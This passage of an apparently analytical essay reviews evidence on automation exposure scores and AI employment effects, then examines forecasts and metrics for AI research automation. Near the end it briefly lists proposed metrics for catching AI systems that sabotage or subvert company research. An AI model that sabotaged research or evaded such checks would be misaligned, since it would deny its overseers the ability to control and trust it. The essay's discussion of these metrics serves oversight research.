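Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers, tax preparers, data entry keyers and photographic process workers the same score, 0.99. If their probabilities were a rough timeline, these jobs should have disappeared at about the same time. Telemarketing jobs halved between 2008 and 2018, while tax preparers declined by a tenth. The number of data entry keyers fell by two thirds between 1999 and 2018, but Handel traces that loss to the personal computers that began to spread in the early 1980s. Occupations with the same high score could therefore be near the end of a long decline or have barely started to shrink.

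Massenkoff concludes from eight decades of forecasts that jobs generally disappear over decades, not years. Handel likewise finds that most of the largest job losses since 1999 came from well-established technologies. Between 1999 and 2018, employment fell by 66 percent among sewing machine operators, 71 percent among switchboard operators and 80 percent among typists.

BLS distinguishes between a technology that works, one that has reached the market, and one that is spreading. It does not change a forecast merely because a technology is feasible. This approach worked well for photographic process workers in the early 2000s. Digital cameras were already displacing film, so BLS adjusted its model to show a decline before one appeared in the employment data. By 2018 the occupation had lost 78 percent of its 1999 jobs. In 1963, by contrast, BLS wrote that airline employment growth would probably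 slow because supersonic airliners would carry more passengers with fewer planes, but those airliners never spread as expected.

Forecasters who wait for evidence can miss rapid change. In 2010, BLS forecast that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the following decade, but it fell by almost half. Frey and Osborne's 0.99 probability of automation for the job was a much better warning. Researchers who give dates have also been too pessimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was pessimistic about radiology jobs over the next five to ten years. The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose slightly over the next three years, from 36,493 to 37,068. Their share of all physicians slipped, however, so Hinton may have been right that radiology would grow more slowly than other specialties.

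### Why high-risk jobs can grow

Employment in a job can grow even as machines take over part of the work, if demand for the product grows fast enough. BLS expected the number of freight and warehouse laborers to fall slightly between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by more than a quarter, possibly because online shopping increased the volume of goods to move. Automated financial advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of personal financial advisors rose by 30 percent over the same decade. Handel suggests that such software may serve people who could not have afforded a human advisor, in which case it displaces no advisors. Demand may also explain why countries with more jobs at risk did not suffer. The OECD found some signs that their productivity grew faster, which would lower prices and lead customers to buy more.

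Employers also give workers other things to do. The number of lawyers grew by 8.5 percent, even though their jobs seemed vulnerable once software could search through large numbers of documents. Document review accounts for only about 4 percent of the hours they bill. Most of the change in what Americans did at work between 2005 and 2015 happened within occupations. Employment counts miss this change because a lawyer who switches from document review to other work is still counted as a lawyer.

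Adoption can be slow even when a machine is cheap and available. Robot vacuum cleaners reached the market in 2002, and vacuuming takes up a meaningful part of a housekeeper's day, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year, but fast food employment kept growing. AI laboratories may well adopt new tools much faster than hotels or restaurants, because they build the technology and employ people eager to try it. Slow adoption in the labor market is therefore weak evidence about the pace inside laboratories.

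### Why slow growth does not prove the ratings right

BLS researchers attribute most of the fall in telemarketing jobs, seemingly Frey and Osborne's best result, to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Both made cold calls less productive, whether or not a machine could do the calling. For programmers, BLS researchers mostly blame offshoring, and for retail workers they consider online shopping and mobile apps more important than AI or robots. In each case the score was right about the occupation's poor prospects but probably wrong about the reason.

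The same problem affects whole groups of jobs. Factory workers have high automation scores, and their numbers have declined partly because computers took over routine tasks. But Atalay points out that imports also displaced them, and that richer households spend more on services and less on goods. Any measure that rates factory jobs high and health care jobs low will therefore look fairly accurate, even if it is wrong about what machines can do.

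Differences in education further complicate the OECD comparison. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, the share of the working-age population with little education fell by about 4 percentage points, so some of the slow growth in high-risk occupations may reflect a shortage of people to fill them. Such a shortage could also explain why the employment rate of less educated people held up about as well as everyone else's. If machines had simply been taking their jobs, one would expect that rate to have fallen.

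Apart from job counts, the OECD study found that workers' average time with their employer, adjusted for age, fell more in occupations at higher risk of automation. Each additional 10 points of risk was associated with a further drop of about a month over seven years. This is consistent with automation making jobs less stable, although trade and falling demand could have the same effect.

Separating these causes would require comparing similar workers whose employers did and did not adopt the technology. Occupational totals don't allow that comparison, so they are too crude for estimating how many jobs automation removed. They are still enough to reject the idea that nearly half of American jobs were about to vanish.

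### The defence that nobody forecast job losses

Frey and Osborne can reply that they estimated only what machines could do. Coelli and Borland accept this point. They tested whether the scores explained any of the difference in growth between occupations, not whether 47 percent of jobs had disappeared.

The defence is sound, but it makes the estimate much less useful. If growth in a high-risk occupation is not evidence against its score, then decline is not evidence for it, and the OECD can no longer cite the difference between 6 and 18 percent as support. Checking a claim about feasibility requires looking at what machines can do. Handel quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who did this in 2017 for grounds maintenance workers, another high-risk occupation. Brooks said there were no robots working in those jobs and had been no realistic demonstrations.

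A government also can't work out from a feasibility estimate how many people will need retraining, or when. Official bodies used the estimates for such purposes anyway. In 2015 the International Labour Organization reported that 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries were at high risk of displacement by technology within a decade or two. By referring to displacement and giving a time frame, it presented an estimate of what machines could do as a forecast of what would happen to workers.

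Participants in the Oxford workshop judged what state-of-the-art equipment could do at the time, and they labelled cashiers automatable. Yet American stores and restaurants employed about 3.6 million cashiers in 2018, slightly more than in 2008. If the workshop was right about the equipment, technical feasibility is a poor guide to when jobs will go. Two decades from 2013 run to 2033, so the losses may still come. If language models now cause them, the scores may turn out to have ranked jobs correctly because of a technology the workshop did not assess.

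Someone could defend ratings of AI research tasks in the same way. A claim that AI could do most of a laboratory's engineering is compatible with almost any pace of progress unless its author says how much faster the research should go and by when.

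## How language-model exposure scores compare with use and employment

The most widely cited ratings of what language models could do at work come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the ratings were made with the company's early-2023 models in mind. Economists have since compared these and similar ratings with records of AI use and more than three years of employment data.

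### The rubric and its headline

A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The work must also be equally good, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Tasks that need additional software score lower because building it takes further investment. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates.

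The authors, together with annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, rated about 2,000 work activities and some of the tasks in O\*NET. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. The human and GPT-4 ratings largely agreed on which occupations were most exposed, but agreed less on individual tasks. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

By this measure, about 80 percent of American workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on counting tasks that need additional software as half exposed. It falls to 3 percent if those tasks count as unexposed and rises to 49 percent if they count as fully exposed. As with the 0.7 cut-off in the older studies, the counting rule changes the result several-fold even though the task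 ratings stay the same.

This definition of exposure does not distinguish between replacing workers and helping them. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that their raters knew language models well but often did not know the occupations. They write that most of the analysis fails if a list of tasks poorly describes how people do their jobs.

### Where people use AI

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the ratings with records of Claude conversations matched to O\*NET tasks. About 97 percent of the use they observed was for tasks that score 0.5 or 1, even though roughly half of all tasks score 0. Tasks that score 1 accounted for 68 percent of the use but make up only about 15 percent of the O\*NET list.

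A rating that only separated desk work from manual work would also do well on this test, because people don't use chatbots to do manual tasks such as washing dishes. Surveys of workers provide a harder test, because they show how much use differs from one occupation to the next. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used a survey that asked Americans between August 2025 and May 2026 whether they used generative AI at work. The share who did ranged from 5 to 87 percent across 141 occupations. The 2023 scores, with full credit for additional software, had a correlation of 0.73 with that share, so they explained just over half of the variation.

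Dominski and colleagues' score for exposure to pre-chatbot machine learning had a correlation of almost exactly zero with AI use, so it clearly matters that raters assess the right technology. However, newer ratings are not always better. The same researchers also rated what AI agents could do in 2026, and that score had a correlation of only 0.57 with use. The increase from their pre-chatbot score to their 2026 score was about as closely correlated with use as the 2023 ratings were. The 2023 ratings are still a good guide to which occupations use AI, even though models have become far more capable since then.

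Exposure scores are a much poorer guide to how much of the work AI does. Massenkoff and McCrory designed their observed exposure measure to track this. It counts only tasks rated as feasible under the rubric, and gives half weight to those where Claude assists a person instead of working automatically. Suppose a worker spends 40 percent of the day on a task that Claude does automatically, 30 percent on one where it assists, and 30 percent on one with no recorded use. Observed exposure is 40 + 15 + 0, or 55 percent.

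The half weight explains some of the gap in computer and mathematical occupations between the 94 percent of work rated feasible and the 33 percent observed. If people used Claude to assist with every task but delegated none, observed exposure would be 50 percent. The measure also leaves out use of other companies' models. But some feasible uses were missing altogether. Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude to authorize drug refills, though the task scores 1 on the rubric and they agree that a language model could speed it up. They suggest that legal constraints, specialized software and the need for a person to check the result can delay adoption. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage.

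The BLS's projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 is also lower in occupations with higher observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 additional points of coverage. The 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. The link with observed exposure only shows that two predictions agree, though, and past BLS forecasts have barely beaten extrapolation.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

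The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a payroll study that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised in August 2026 with data through June. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the period, and divided occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings from the 2023 study.

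Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

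Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in other occupations. The decline was steeper in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude than in those where they mostly use it for assistance, as one would expect if AI were replacing some entry-level work.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case. College graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed group, so comparing occupations by exposure partly compares them by education. Among firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved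 the difference to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. They argue that this adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. On that view, the two figures give a range for AI's effect.

The decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT, which makes its cause harder to identify. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. If nothing else had been happening, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Whatever was reducing relative employment in exposed occupations before ChatGPT may have continued to do so afterwards.

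ADP's payroll data also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions in the survey's population weights. They also report that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, which earlier versions used for their headline figures, have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

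The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and adjusting for exposure to interest rates hardly changes it. Five other exposure measures show a similar pattern, so the finding does not depend on one set of ratings. But one of those measures dates from 2018 and concerns machine learning in general. If the decline looks much the same under a score designed for an older technology, the cause may be something other than language models that exposed office jobs have in common.

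### Clerks more than programmers

Dominski and colleagues found a decline among young workers in different data, from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They split O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate each subtask's exposure at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They then compared occupations whose exposure scores had risen by different amounts, adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics.

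Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each additional 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computing job. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed almost no difference. Total employment fell by about 2 percent for the same difference in exposure, too little to distinguish from no change.

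The losses were mostly among young workers without a college degree. Customer service representatives accounted for 35 percent of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter of occupations. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest increase in exposure but accounted for only 2 percent of the estimated effect on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* has a compatible result, with exposure making a clearer difference among occupations with few graduates than among those with many. The results of both studies suggest that clerical work also deserves attention, though public discussion has focused on graduates and software developers.

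About two fifths of Dominski and colleagues' estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held up or grew. Growing demand for health care could produce this pattern even if AI had no effect. Remote work is another possible explanation, because managers may be reluctant to train beginners at a distance. Adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduces the estimated decline by up to half. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, also found that accounting for remote work weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied a similar method to payroll records, the link remained.

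Massenkoff and McCrory used the CPS to compare how often people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations and in occupations with no observed exposure. The two rates diverged in 2024. Relative to the rate for unexposed jobs, the rate of starting exposed jobs has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to education.

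Several studies suggest that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations, although two of them use the same government survey and so share its sampling errors. The evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. Dominski and colleagues cite work showing that the job market for AI-exposed occupations had begun to weaken in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### Unemployment and the economy as a whole

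If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should rise among the most exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 percent with none, and found that the difference had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect an increase of about 1 percentage point in this difference, so it would easily detect a doubling of unemployment in exposed jobs from 3 to 6 percent. Unemployment in the whole workforce doubled in the 2007–09 recession.

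*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates showed no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers.

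These results do not rule out the decline in hiring. The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so someone who never gets a first job in customer service does not count as an unemployed customer service representative. A graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is still evidence against the more alarming claim that AI is leaving large numbers of new graduates without work.

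The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than usual. Its researchers reason that large-scale automation by AI would shrink the share of people working in the occupations at greatest risk. Their first report, summarized for Brookings, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted a later report that still described AI's effects on the labor market as "largely speculative". The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

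The Yale and ADP results are compatible because the mix of occupations is a good measure of widespread disruption but a poor one of changes in a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent shortfall among those in exposed jobs hardly affects the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall.

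### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

All these American studies compare occupations, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of AI use to Danish administrative records to compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with others that had not. The first version of the study used surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024.

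The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reports that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that workers felt more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on pay and hours by comparing how much each had changed among adopters and non-adopters. They found no effect on either, for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result was the same for intensive users and for early-career jobs. Adoption was associated with people changing occupations and doing different tasks.

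Subtracting the change among non-adopters removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as higher interest rates. Comparisons between American occupations remove such effects less cleanly, which is a reason to take the Danish result seriously. Dominski and colleagues also cite three other studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers.

The Danish method also has weaknesses. Firms choose whether to adopt chatbots, and those that do may have been changing in other ways. Firms without chatbots may also stop hiring beginners if they expect AI to do the work soon, and the comparison would miss that effect. The surveys also took place before reasoning models and agents had spread through workplaces. Dominski and colleagues date those changes to January 2025 and January 2026, and their estimated decline among young American workers is largest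 in 2026. The Danish study is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on earnings or hours, but weaker evidence about the effects of later systems.

### The size and timing of the effects

The older automation scores ranked occupations more accurately than they predicted the size or timing of job losses. The same is true of the language-model scores so far, although their rankings match language-model use much better than they match employment.

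A 2025 study by Frank and colleagues tested how well exposure scores predict which occupations have a high risk of unemployment. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores were only weakly correlated with one another, sometimes negatively, and that none predicted unemployment risk well by itself. Frank and colleagues combined five of them, including Frey and Osborne's and the 2023 language-model ratings, and gave the most informative ones more weight. The combination explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations.

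This is an improvement, but it does not show that AI causes 30 percent of the differences. Exposure overlaps with education, skills and location. When Frank and colleagues included those as well, they explained 75.5 percent of the variation. The exposure scores contributed 18 points of that, and the other characteristics explained the rest. A combination weighted towards the most informative scores will also tend to fit the data better than any single score. A stronger test would keep the weights fixed and check whether the combined score predicts unemployment in later years.

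Estimates of the effect have also changed as researchers have revised their methods and added data. Lund and colleagues describe an earlier version of Dominski and Lee's study as among the first evidence that exposure predicts what happens to workers. In that version, 10 more points of exposure went with a fall of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in employment by early 2025. The November 2026 version uses a different exposure score and another year of data, and finds no significant change in total employment.

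Measured productivity gains also suggest that the rubric overstates how much time AI has saved. The rubric requires AI to halve the time a task takes, which would raise output per hour by 100 percent. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. A gain of 30 percent means the work takes 23 percent less time, less than half the reduction the rubric requires. Their review is from September 2025, so it does not cover the latest models. Gains across a worker's whole job can also be smaller than gains on single tasks, because the job usually includes some tasks that AI cannot speed up. Eloundou and colleagues said they expected such a gap.

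The 2023 scores contain no dates, so they could not have predicted when a decline would begin. Dominski and colleagues estimate that for each additional 12 points of exposure, young workers' employment fell by 3 to 5 percent over three-year periods ending in 2025 and by about 8 percent over those ending in 2026. The later estimate uses only two quarters of data, and they caution that it cannot separate the effect of agents from other changes early in 2026. Their score assigns dates to new capabilities, but they chose the dates after the systems had appeared.

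The gap between AI use and employment decline is especially wide in computing. The 2023 ratings correctly put programming among the most exposed work, and by 2026 about four fifths of programmers and software developers said they used AI. Yet computing occupations contributed almost nothing to the estimated decline in young workers. Employers may have kept their programmers because AI saved little time, or because faster programmers made more projects worth doing. AI could speed up an AI laboratory's work a great deal if the second explanation is right, but would speed it up little if the first is.

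## Stating what is being forecast and how it will be scored

Frey and Osborne gave their 47 percent estimate a loose time span of a decade or two and named no observation that would prove it wrong. They could have made a checkable claim about machines, for example by defining each high-risk occupation's score as the probability that, by the end of 2023, equipment on sale in the United States would be able to do all of the occupation's O\*NET tasks at no more than the workers' cost. About 90 of every 100 occupations scoring 0.9 should then pass, and a panel named in advance would watch demonstrations and decide which did.

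A checkable claim about employment might have been that by 2023, BLS data would show, for example, 20 percent fewer jobs in those occupations than if the previous decade's growth had continued.

Forecasts of AI research automation need the same details, because the predicted date depends heavily on what is being forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organization with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

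### The targets in use

A forecast could predict the share of AI research that will be automated. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their slower scenarios once AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. Scoring a forecast of that threshold requires choosing a unit, such as tasks or researchers' hours. A laboratory could hand 40 of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list to AI systems and still have its researchers working full time on the rest.

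Other targets compare AI with people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, used the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now uses a slightly weaker milestone called Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

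No company is likely to face either choice, so someone has to judge what it would prefer. Both tests also compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass both and still have good reason to keep its staff, because people working with AI might do better than AI alone. We therefore can't tell from headcount whether a company has reached the milestone.

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached this goal on schedule. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much a person may help, and OpenAI did the measuring itself. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under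 human supervision. This goal is even harder to score because today's agents already contribute to such advances.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes another OpenAI threshold, from the company's safety framework. A model crosses it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's safety policy instead sets a threshold for the pace of progress: compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

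METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also asked about pace in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They used "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

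This threefold acceleration is a bigger change than it sounds, because growth in effective compute compounds. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, Anthropic's threshold, read in the same terms, would require a hundredfold increase in one year. The survey's threshold would require a thousandfold increase in each of two years, or a millionfold increase in total.

### Meeting one target and missing another

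Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2026 would meet some of these targets and miss others. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the company is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A full year at twice the historical rate would meet Anthropic's threshold if the historical rate is close to that of 2018 to 2024. It would fall well short of a threefold acceleration.

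METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If only AI's contribution counts, Anthropic also falls short of its own threshold. Lifland and colleagues don't expect the Superhuman AI Researcher until 2027, while OpenAI says it already has its research intern.

Targets based on the amount of code are especially easy to meet without a matching gain in research. METR (2026) considers researchers who spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code as before. If none of their other work speeds up, a standard economic model predicts that their research output will rise to about 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of eight). A forecast of five times as much code would then be correct, even though research output had not tripled.

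### The pilot survey

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed only 18 people, around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025. Eight were experts with experience in machine-learning research or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The organizers then asked participants to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. It would do so almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' minds. With so few participants, though, one or two different answers could change either median.

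Both the experts and the superforecasters thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. They disagreed more when asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. These superforecasters could accept the capability but doubt its effect, much as some economists accept an exposure score but doubt that jobs will disappear.

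The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences for society. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The main question would be difficult to score. It covers faster progress from any cause, so a surge in spending on chips could produce a "yes" without any automation, although participants thought this unlikely. Scoring it would also require deciding when an old and a new model perform equally well. The organizers leave this to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would compare the models' economic value. METR found signs that participants had interpreted the terms differently, and their answers to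 several questions varied by orders of magnitude.

### Dated forecasts and their revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes forecast dates for AI milestones and revises them often. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that matches human experts generally, but their median dates were later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the new model assumed partial automation would speed up research less.

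In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They now thought it was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So his date changed partly because he thought AI was improving faster and partly because he now required a shorter time horizon.

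By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest uplift forecast, the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

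This date depends heavily on the estimate of how much AI speeds up engineers today. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for this uplift is 1.04 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times in an internal survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, the lower figure gives a date in 2030 and the higher one September 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised a more basic objection, that even a large speed-up of human engineers doesn't show that AI can work without them. One reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it.

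Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave probabilities that are easier to score. He put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The model's probabilities were 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he considered too confident.

The AI Futures Project now assumes in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admits that it was previously unclear about this. Forecasts that rest on this assumption need a rule for when a slowdown cancels them. In the summer of 2026, for instance, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. A pause that short should hardly matter, but a six-month pause might.

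In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again, and all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's new estimate of Anthropic's pace, which is very uncertain. The group published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted these would overturn the conclusion.

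Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30, but calls these guesses unstable.

Few forecasts in this field have reached their target dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. The result depended on how they averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the averaging rule in advance.

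### Measurements that could settle a forecast

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Ten of them relate to how much of the research AI is doing or how fast AI is improving. The table combines two that concern AI's authority inside a company.

| Metric | What it could settle | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI can do a given kind of task | Real projects are longer and less clearly defined |
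| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Whether AI is improving faster | The cause may be something other than automation |
| Staff surveys | Which teams and tasks AI seems to help most | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities also change |
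| Number and performance of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | People may become more valuable until automation is complete |
| Computing power by use | Whether AI agents are doing more internal work | Customer demand also affects the split |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to machines | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| AI's role in major decisions and its permission to act alone | How far companies trust AI to direct research | Formal rules may differ from practice |

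The other four metrics concern supervision. They cover tests of whether a company would catch an AI sabotaging its research, tests for misaligned behavior, defects in AI-generated work, and real attempts by AI to subvert research. They could settle a forecast about human control but would be of little use for scoring one about speed.

Toner and colleagues propose a similar list and mark which indicators are most valuable and which are easiest to collect. They give both marks to the length of task AI can complete, the pace of improvement in training techniques, and researchers' own impressions. Measures of "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people, would also be valuable but hardly exist. They also suggest tracking the gap between a company's internal and public models, since a large gap would make public test scores a poor guide to the models its researchers use.

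More data probably won't end the dispute between people who expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly and people who expect it to plateau. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first group can blame poor software tools, and if AI automates many more tasks, the second can say those were the easy ones. Either explanation might be right, but both groups could state beforehand which result, by which date, would count against their view.

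Companies would collect most of this information themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and Toner and colleagues warn that they might release information selectively to attract investment. If a forecast relies on company data, someone outside the company therefore needs to check that data.

### A forecast that can be scored

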